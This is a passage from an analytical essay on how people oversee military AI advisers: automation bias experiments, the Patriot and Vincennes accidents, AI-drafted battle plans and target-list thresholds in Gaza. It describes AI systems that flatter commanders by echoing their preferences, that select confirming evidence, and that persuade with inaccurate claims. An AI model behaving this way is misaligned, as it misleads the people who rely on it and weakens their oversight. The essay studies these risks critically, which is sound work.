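The people, the software and the quality of the checks are the same in both columns. If silence means refusal, overload leaves more than 800 legitimate targets unstruck, some of which may fire on the army's own troops. If silence means approval, overload leads to about 45 unsound strikes in an hour. The argument from volume is most convincing when silence means approval, because reviewers who fall behind approve the excess without doing anything. When silence means refusal, they must actively approve what they have not read, and the argument is incomplete without a reason why they would.

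They might do so because other things besides the formal rule affect which response is easier. If headquarters asks for a written explanation whenever a recommendation lapses, an officer can avoid the paperwork by approving. A button that approves 50 targets at once also makes approval easier, just as batching made it easier for Cigna's doctors to deny claims. The system still requires a human decision, but the strikes begin to resemble those in the right-hand column.

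Operators can also change the default without realising it. After a US Patriot air-defence unit shot down a friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before anything fired. By ARI's account, an officer later ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare. The system was in automatic mode and immediately engaged a second friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

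Whether an unanswered recommendation should count as approval or refusal depends on the target. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, a crew that falls behind may die if silence means refusal, and ARI exempts such defensive systems from its proposed delay. For a building in a city, where waiting usually does less harm and a mistake may kill a family, the case for treating silence as refusal is much stronger. An army that wants its overloaded officers to err toward refusal can require a written reason for every strike on a building but none for letting a recommendation lapse.

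## How people use machine advice in experiments and in past accidents

An officer who has time to read a recommendation can still accept bad advice or reject good advice. **Automation bias** means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. **Algorithm aversion** means rejecting a machine's output even when following it would be better. Critics who fear that software now makes the decisions are mostly worried about automation bias. If trained officers were more prone to algorithm aversion, they would reject a lot of good advice but would still be making the decisions.

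### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An **error of commission** is acting on wrong machine advice, as when an officer attacks a farmhouse because software has labelled it a command post. An **error of omission** is failing to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the officer attacks a real command post without noticing the clinic next door. Checking the software's advice may prevent the first mistake, but preventing the second requires someone to look for problems the software has not flagged.

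*Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) summarises the best-known experiments, which come from aviation. In a 1999 flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, some participants had an automated aid that warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, they noticed it 59 per cent of the time, while participants without an aid noticed the same problems 97 per cent of the time. The researchers had told the first group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, so knowing that the aid was fallible was not enough to make people check it.

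An aid like this can do harm even if it is usually right. If people notice every problem the aid flags but only 59 per cent of the rest, the aid would have to flag about 93 per cent of all problems for them to do as well as people working without it.

A small NASA study from 1992 tested errors of commission. Flight crews using an electronic checklist received an instruction to shut down their first engine because of fire damage, although the ordinary instruments showed that the second engine was in worse condition. Three-quarters of them shut down the first engine, compared with one-quarter of the crews using a paper checklist. In recordings, the crews with the electronic checklist also discussed much less information before acting.

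Algorithm aversion is also common. Berger and colleagues' participants rejected most of the good advice that contradicted them. The same officer can make both mistakes, confirming labels on lorries all morning without looking, then wrongly overruling the software about a building he thinks he recognises. Training officers to be more suspicious may reduce unchecked approvals but lead them to reject more good advice.

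### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues looked for both failures in future army officers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, they limited the public group to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In the first five of these, the features were partly hidden but a careful person could still find the answer. In the last five, one feature was completely hidden.

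After each judgement, most participants received advice from a supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was said either to have "undergone extensive testing and training" or to be still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. Participants in one of the nine conditions received no advice and could not change their answers.

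The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the trials, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model of only the 870 trials with wrong advice. Leaving out the other trials, roughly half the total, about doubles the rates. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the difference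 between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues call these cases algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But if about half of the cadets' 516 trials came with correct advice, the 229 cases of "aversion" would be almost nine-tenths of those trials. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly while practising, so they are very unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count almost certainly includes many cases in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent therefore do not show that people reject good advice nearly half the time.

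Cadets were about as likely to change their answers after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI, which is another reason to doubt that they disliked algorithms. They switched in 6.1 per cent of cases after advice from a person and 6.5 per cent after advice from an AI, a difference that is not statistically significant. The description of the adviser's training mattered more. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public made almost no distinction. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of switching, so these comparisons are more informative than the exact levels. The comparisons suggest that cadets based their trust on the evidence they had about the adviser, as justified deference requires.

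### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI probably helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public group did and worried more about its dangers. But in the researchers' model, people who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets' advantage also remained after the researchers controlled for knowledge of AI, so something else may explain it.

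One possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with a first answer when a well-tested adviser disagrees. The model adjusts for accuracy in practice, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when people had more experience of AI, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

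The experiment also differs from military work in ways that probably made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven usually sees the software's yellow box first. Participants also had no queue of other cases and no superior who expected them to agree. The adviser never stayed silent about a problem they could have reported, so they had no chance to make an error of omission.

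Ten rounds are also too few for people to get used to a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which checking a good adviser brings less benefit. The cadets' 8.3 per cent may therefore be too low for officers who have watched a system give correct answers for months.

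### Beginners and senior officers

The public group came from an earlier, much larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft test to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be in between.

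The results broadly followed this curve. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well during practice.

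This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the curve counts every change of answer, including those from wrong to right. The beginners may simply have taken more advice of both kinds. There were also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI will make officers more careful, since the introduction might teach them just enough to make them overconfident.

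When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as well tested, participants were more likely to follow a human analyst than an AI, but they were more likely to follow the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even unfinished software to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced person.

Senior officers are harder to recruit for experiments. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read descriptions of fictional AI technologies in a large war and rated how much they trusted the technologies. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians it killed.

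On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for carrying out strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

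Lushenko takes this as evidence against the view that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. It does show that senior officers make distinctions when they think about AI in general. But the survey gave them figures for how precise each technology was and how many people it killed, which an officer looking at a single recommendation usually doesn't know. It also measured their stated trust without giving them any advice to accept or reject. Skitka's participants knew their aid was fallible and still overlooked problems it had missed, so an officer may sincerely distrust AI in a survey and still rely on it too much at work.

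### Patriot crews in Iraq

Experiments cannot reproduce the danger of combat, so researchers often turn to two American air-defence accidents. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in the whole campaign, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side. The other nine targets were Iraqi ballistic missiles.

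Hawley, of the Army Research Laboratory, used the official boards of inquiry to explain why the crews had failed to stop these mistakes. The general who commissioned the work worried about "absolute trust in automation". Hawley found that earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify targets, but training had not included the warnings. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its crews learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question". They practised fixed drills more than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

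The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, which would leave little time to examine each target, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles.

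Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would make this mistake about twice. If it also detected nine real missiles in that period, nearly one in five of its missile warnings would be false, even though it had identified more than 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. An operator who knew only that the software was almost always right would badly overestimate the chance that any particular warning was true.

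The accidents had other causes too. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, and Patriot batteries had poor links to other radars and headquarters, so even crews who were more sceptical might have lacked the information to recognise the mistake. They may also have lacked the skill, because Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong.

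If ARI's account of the second shootdown is right, it was more a case of someone accidentally releasing an automatic system than of someone accepting bad advice.

Even so, the inquiries support the view that Patriot crews relied on the software too much, but they make it hard to attribute this to weakness in individual operators. Hawley warns against blaming crews for doing what they were trained to do. Their position was a little like that of Crown Prince Wilhelm, who deferred on orders. Kahn and colleagues similarly say that when senior people set procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault is theirs.

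### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's crew mistook the jet for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after the ship's radar detected it, Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

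The Vincennes carried Aegis, an advanced system of radar and computers, and people have since used the accident as an example of two opposite failures. French and Lindsay describe it as automation bias, saying that Aegis misidentified the airliner as an F-14 and nobody in the command crew disagreed. Kahn and colleagues describe it as a rejection of good advice, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it.

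The official inquiry contradicts both. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis collected accurate data but could not identify aircraft types, and nobody had ever claimed that it could. People still had to decide what the aircraft was. One officer did suggest that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

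The F-14 label began when a crewman saw a military identification code on a separate indicator and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the indicator was still set to pick up signals from the airport. The military code never appeared in the main Aegis data, which contained only a signal of the type airliners send, although military aircraft could send it too. This first mistake has something in common with automation bias, since the crewman accepted a misleading reading from a machine.

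The next mistake came in the last minute, when a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height and speeding up, as if to attack. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing steadily, and the petty officer's own screen would have shown the same. The investigators thought stress and expectation had distorted his perception, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". Once he was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he may have seen the descent he expected.

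The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report without looking at the screen in front of him. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" colleagues who had been reliable before. Rogers, busy with the gunboats, relied on this officer in turn and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

Correct readings might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the reports of a descent were decisive, since the aircraft was still flying towards the ship from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the reports might have been decisive.

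The American military was investigating itself, and had reason to protect both the captain and an expensive radar system. Its first public statements had also been wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's early account, in which the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, with the investigation's finding that it was climbing inside the corridor. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the crew rather than Aegis. But the key evidence doesn't depend on the crew's memories or the Navy's opinion of its radar, because the ship's computers had recorded the climb and witnesses on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also described the aircraft as gaining height. Some of the frigate's crew thought it was an airliner.

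The Vincennes crew had accurate measurements and failed to check their beliefs against them. On this evidence, the case isn't a clear example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no correct recommendation to reject. They deferred too readily, but mostly to each other. Defenders of AI advisers can fairly point out that human advice passed through three people without anyone checking it, and that software that clearly showed the aircraft climbing might have helped.

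The ship's displays also made the human mistake harder to notice. A crew member labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and senior officers shared. The label was a guess, but it appeared among the radar data, and the screens could not show the aircraft's changing altitude, which might have raised doubts about the label.

The two accidents make it hard to give crews a simple rule about trust. More suspicion of the software's classifications might have saved the aircraft over Iraq, while closer attention to the computer's data might have saved the airliner. In both cases, the operators needed to distinguish what the system could measure reliably from what it or a colleague was only inferring.

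### How readily trained people defer

The West Point results are evidence against the idea that military people accept whatever a machine tells them. Cadets who had formed their own view and could check the answer usually kept that view despite wrong advice. But most of the flight crews in the NASA study followed the wrong instruction, even though their job required them to read instruments. One likely reason is that the cadets had to answer before seeing the advice, while the electronic checklist gave the crews an answer before they had worked one out. However, the tasks differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

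How much people defer also depends on what their organisation teaches them. Deference is sometimes right, even for experts. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick while a computer sets the aircraft's angle, because correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilots still watch the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

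Kahn argues that just putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but she is hopeful that armed forces can manage the problem better than businesses do. They can test their systems thoroughly, and they have unusual control over how their people train and work. That control helps only if training reflects the test results. Carrier pilots, for example, learn to leave one predictable manoeuvre to a computer that performs it better than they can. But Patriot crews learned to trust their software in crowded skies, although the Army's own tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified objects in those conditions.

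## Authority over which options the commander sees

Training can teach a commander when to doubt a recommendation, but it doesn't help with a plan the commander never sees. Suppose a commander would rank five possible plans A, B, C, D and E, from best to worst, and the planning software shows only C, D and E. The commander studies all three carefully and freely picks C, but whoever or whatever drew up the list had already ruled out A and B.

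Checks for rubber-stamping would miss this, because they test how a reviewer handles recommendations, and the loss here comes from plans that nobody recommended.

An adviser who knows the commander's preferences can steer the choice by deciding which plans to show. If the commander ranks five plans from A (most preferred) to E (least preferred) and the adviser must show three, the adviser can get A, B or C chosen, but not D or E, because any three plans include one the commander prefers to both. An adviser who has to show only two can also get D chosen. An adviser who shows a single plan, as Lerch recommended in 1942, can get any plan chosen that the commander prefers to doing nothing. In general, an adviser who must show k plans cannot get any of the commander's k − 1 least favourite plans chosen.

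Demanding more options protects the commander if they are real alternatives. An adviser who can invent plans could present a favourite alongside two hopeless ones. The instructions for *COA-GPT*, a research system that drafts courses of action, guard against the crudest version of this by requiring every plan to be feasible and significantly different from the others.

Software can steer a commander's choice without anyone intending it. For example, it might leave out a plan because the plan depends on a ferry that is missing from the database.

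Civilian evidence suggests that changing the list of options can change the decision. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) reports an experiment with AI-generated "future selves" in which 20 per cent of participants chose a third option that the system had added to their own two, compared with 2.7 per cent of a control group. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the added option from that of the avatar presenting it, and avatars for the original options also made people more likely to change their minds.

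A shorter list can also help. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which an AI agent estimates the value of every available action, and the person chooses from a smaller set based on those estimates. This improved people's decisions. Commanders cannot study every possible plan, so they have always needed someone to sift their options. The danger, as with Maven's ranking of strike units, is that the estimates may leave out something the commander cares about.

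### Steering the choice without hiding a plan

An adviser that lists every plan can still influence the choice by ranking them. If the list is long enough, the commander will read only the top of it, so whatever sorts the list also decides which plans the commander considers. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in a 2025 US Air Force experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to a single problem.

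A default makes one plan easier to choose. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article on AI planning with a fictional story in which software drafts strike orders and reassigns air-defence units before the duty officer asks for either. She can still refuse, but she has 60 seconds to decide and would have to create any other plan from scratch.

**Displayed confidence** can also make a recommendation look stronger than it is. In the same story, the system gives 98.7 per cent confidence in its warning of a drone attack, but the officer suspects that the enemy is trying to bait NATO into firing first. A figure based on the drones' flight path and signals could be accurate about what they are without helping her work out why the enemy sent them.

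**Omitted evidence** caused trouble in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf report that a team asked Donovan, a language-model system, for a plan early in the game. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. When the players noticed the problem half an hour in, one still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Because of the mistake, the team adjusted late and nearly lost. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that this is an anecdote about one team, but it illustrates how a first plan can shape a discussion even after people have found its main flaw.

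**Persuasive wording** may give language models a further advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 online participants. In text conversations about British policies, AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The models averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When limited to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

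The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could rarely tell when a persuader was making things up. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months among the people the researchers surveyed again.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested members of the public rather than commanders. The participants had little at stake, and the models had instructions to persuade them. Officers who know the subject may be harder to persuade. But a commander often has to choose a plan the same day, so the effect could matter even if it fades months later. A headquarters could limit the danger by holding the case for each plan to the same short word limit, much as Hobbes wanted counsellors to be brief.

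### Who wrote the plans in military exercises

Recent planning exercises differ widely in how much control people kept over the options. The staff of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division kept nearly all of it during training at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains who took part, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, describe the exercise in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The brigade's plans officer worked out courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer instead of asking AI for them.

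The brigade's staff mostly used AI to write up decisions that people had made. The plans officer described the plan aloud for 20 minutes while colleagues added details, and half an hour later the staff had a draft order. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades. The tools also made mistakes, such as inventing names for control measures and getting travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these mistakes because they checked the drafts. The captains were assessing their own staff, without a comparison group, in an exercise where nobody was jamming their connection.

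AI could still have affected the options at Fort Polk. Before planning began, the staff used it to extract tasks and constraints from the division's order. People checked the results, but if the AI had added a restriction that wasn't in the order and nobody had noticed, the planners might have ruled out a good plan because of it. Later, the brigade's executive officer had AI write difficult questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early. Such questions can help the commander consider more possibilities while people still write the answers.

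Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College also used AI mainly at the start of planning, before developing courses of action. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the year's five planning exercises, but often preferred to discuss problems with each other. The surveys and usage data suggest that people wrote most of the plans, but don't show how many options came from the model or how many of those the students rejected.

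The students were more eager to use the model outside their own specialities. An artillery officer, for example, consulted it more readily when playing a logistics planner. He had more to learn in that role, but he was also less able to notice if a good option was missing.

Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring teams to use AI output at set points, including when they compare courses of action. This could bring in ideas the team had missed, but Wilcox and Metcalf advise people to think about a problem before giving it to a model. A team that has already listed its own options can see which ones the software adds and which it leaves out.

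At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, the staff brought two plans to a wargame and AI judged how they would fare. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by an instructor and two students, reports that when the staff's instructions described every friendly action in detail, the AI consistently favoured their own side and people often had to intervene. A shorter description gave results the staff found more realistic. If a headquarters described one plan in more detail than another, that plan might win the comparison for that reason alone.

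In one turn, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies. The AI predicted that the friendly force would keep 75 per cent of its strength and reduce the enemy to 40 per cent. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The AI attributed the result to air and artillery support, which the staff had assumed would have little effect. When they reran the turn with weaker support, friendly strength fell to between 55 and 70 per cent, so they accepted the original reasoning.

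The staff were right to question the result, and the exchange exposed an assumption they had not noticed. But the reruns showed only that the AI's answers changed sensibly when its inputs changed. They did not test whether air and artillery support would be that effective. An adviser who predicts how each plan will turn out can strongly influence the choice, even if people wrote every plan.

AI wrote all the plans in the 2024 tests of *COA-GPT*. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory used a version of the video game StarCraft II in which a friendly force had to cross a river and seize an objective. They had each version of the system generate five plans and simulated each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. The system also lost more friendly units than the expert, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start while the expert could adjust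 throughout the game.

The model used in those tests is now several generations old, but their design is still instructive because nobody played a commander choosing between options. The researchers asked for one plan at a time, and the "human feedback" was the same two instructions in every case. People changed the plans, but the tests provide little evidence about whether a commander would have noticed that a better plan was missing.

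The US Air Force came closer to testing such a choice in its DASH experiments, which gave AI tools to crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. According to an Air Force statement reported by Breaking Defense, the tools helped produce three times as many valid solutions in the first of three experiments held in 2025, with about the same error rate as people.

In the second, crews had to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general as saying that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. He added that some of the AI's plans were not completely viable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. The Department of War nonetheless says the software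 is as accurate as people. Both accounts could be true, because people's plans often fail too.

In the third experiment, the best AI tool generated plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

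The colonel in charge gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. One participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read it. In the Air Force's model, writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

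Crews could build on the AI's plans or reject them. One lieutenant called some of the plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the published results do not include how many plans the crews rejected, or how many they added after seeing the AI's list. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes a further experiment in July 2026 but gives no figures for the number or quality of the plans.

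A viability rate also cannot show whether the best plan was on the list. All ten plans might work while an eleventh would have worked with half the losses. The Air Force could test this by having crews write their own plans before seeing the AI's, then asking experts to rank all the plans together without knowing which were the AI's. If the crews' plans often came first, officers who saw only the AI's list would often miss a better plan.

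Defenders of AI advisers might expect the test to favour the software. Gallitelli (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that a human staff usually has time to compare only two or three courses of action. In the third experiment, about half of the human plans were unusable. Software could show the commander plans that a tired staff would have missed. This argument is strong if the software offers different ideas rather than 300 variations on one.

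The officer commanding the unit that hosts the experiments told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be "the final decision-maker" and that the number of available decisions is growing. The more options there are, the more the final decision depends on how the software sorts them.

### When the adviser agrees with the commander

Some models steer users too little and tell them what they want to hear, a fault called sycophancy. *Digital Yes‐Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines this as a risk in military software that helps with targeting and planning. Armies may soon have many AI assistants. The Dutch army, for example, is developing its own version of ChatGPT, called DefGPT, according to the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague.

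A model that only repeats the commander's preference has little authority, because it would have recommended whichever plan the commander preferred. The commander makes the decision, but may wrongly believe that a second adviser has checked it.

Suppose a commander is right about a yes-or-no question 70 per cent of the time, and an independent adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right in 56 per cent of cases and both wrong in 6 per cent. When they agree, the commander can therefore be about 90 per cent sure of the answer. If the adviser instead echoes the commander, they will always agree, but the answer will be right only 70 per cent of the time.

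A model can mislead in this way without making a false statement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, the first of which was 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and received another set that fitted the rule.

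Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which follows the actual rule but also fits the wrong guess. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent when the examples came from a random list, regardless of their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

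Batista and Griffiths explain this as a problem of sampling. Even a perfectly logical person will become more confident in a wrong belief when given evidence selected to fit it, if they assume the selection was neutral. A commander who expects an attack from the north and asks for supporting reports may receive five accurate ones but not a sixth that suggests an attack from the south.

The experiment was a five-minute online game, and officers have other sources of information. But it suggests that, as a simple precaution, they could ask for the evidence before revealing a preference. TechTarget describes a supporting study by the AI Security Institute, in which models showed almost no sycophancy when people asked a question and much more when they stated the same idea as a claim.

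A planning model needs the commander's objective as input, but not the commander's preferred plan. Kwik thinks better models will not be enough, and recommends training users and developing procedures for cases where the other proposed remedies fail. One such procedure might be for a second officer to query the model without mentioning the commander's view.

### Setting the objective and the threshold

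Defenders of AI advisers can reply that people control the options by telling the software what to look for. A commander sets the objective, and someone chooses the **threshold**, the minimum score a plan or target needs to appear on the list. On this view, software that follows these instructions has no more authority than a clerk who sorts files by date.

Such choices can give people a great deal of control. But software needs an exact version of the objective, and the person who writes it may not be the commander. In *COA-GPT*, researchers scored plans by adding ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracting ten for each friendly unit lost, with further points for crossing and retreating over bridges. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit leaves this score unchanged, but a commander with no reserves would consider the trade a loss.

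Gallitelli objects that the score also leaves out civilian harm, morale and the uncertainty of war. He compares it to the body counts the US military used to measure progress in Vietnam. People chose that measure too, and it encouraged units to exaggerate enemy deaths. According to a later study that Gallitelli cites, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought body counts were effective. An objective set by humans can therefore lead an army in a direction few of its commanders would have chosen.

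Setting a threshold can matter even more than approving individual targets. Suppose software scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The figures below are invented, but Israeli forces reportedly used thresholds of this kind in Gaza.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Added by loosening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Names listed by mistake | 50 | 400 | 350 |
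| Share of names that are mistakes | 5% | 13.3% | 17.5% |
| Mistakes left if reviewers catch 80% | 10 | 80 | 70 |

Loosening the threshold adds 1,650 correct names and 350 wrong ones. Whether to accept that tradeoff is a grave decision, and whoever sets the threshold makes it for all 2,000 people at once. An officer who approves names one at a time doesn't see the tradeoff, only a file and a score that don't show whether the name would have been on the stricter list.

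Careful reviewers could not easily undo the choice. They would have to catch 97.5 per cent of the mistakes in the longer list, rather than 80 per cent in the shorter one, to let only ten through, and they would have three times as many names to check. Marking the 2,000 added files would help, since a reviewer who knew that more than one in six of them was wrong would have reason to check them more carefully.

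*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that when schools, hospitals and welfare agencies turn risk into a probability and opportunity into an eligibility threshold, they shape what people can choose before anyone offers them a choice.

Setting a threshold is real human control if the person setting it has the authority and understands the consequences. A commander might review a checked sample of names from the lists that a looser and a stricter threshold produce, learn that the looser one would add about 350 mistakes, and choose the stricter one. That is a decision about the whole list, and the commander could revise it if later checks found more mistakes than expected. A commander who picks 0.7 over 0.8 without knowing what either number means has formal authority but little real control.

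Sometimes nobody makes the decision. Suppose the supplier delivers the software with a threshold of 0.7 because that setting did well in tests, and the army leaves it alone. At first the software produces the list of 1,000 names. Months later, engineers update the model to miss fewer real fighters. The new version gives higher scores, so the same threshold produces 3,000 names. The engineers want a more sensitive model, the commander wants enough targets, and each reviewer judges one file at a time. None of them compares the 1,650 correct names the update added with the 350 mistakes it added.

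The army could prevent this by treating the threshold like an order. A named commander would sign off on the threshold, the expected length of the list and the expected number of mistakes. If an update changed either figure, it would need a new signature before officers could use the list.

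## Target lists in Gaza and the school strike in Minab

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used software that scored people in this way, and its list of names grew or shrank as officers moved the threshold. Nearly everything outsiders know about the software comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the military denies the most important part of their account. There is more public evidence about the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, where the main dispute is whether AI played any part in the mistake.

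### What the Gospel and Lavender reportedly did

The Israeli military acknowledges the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023, the military said on its website that the software extracts intelligence automatically and passes a recommendation to an analyst, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match would be a good result if analysts worked out each case for themselves, but it would also occur if they had stopped disagreeing with the software.

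In a 2023 interview, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the war of May 2021, he said, a machine produced 100 in a single day, and the military attacked half of them.

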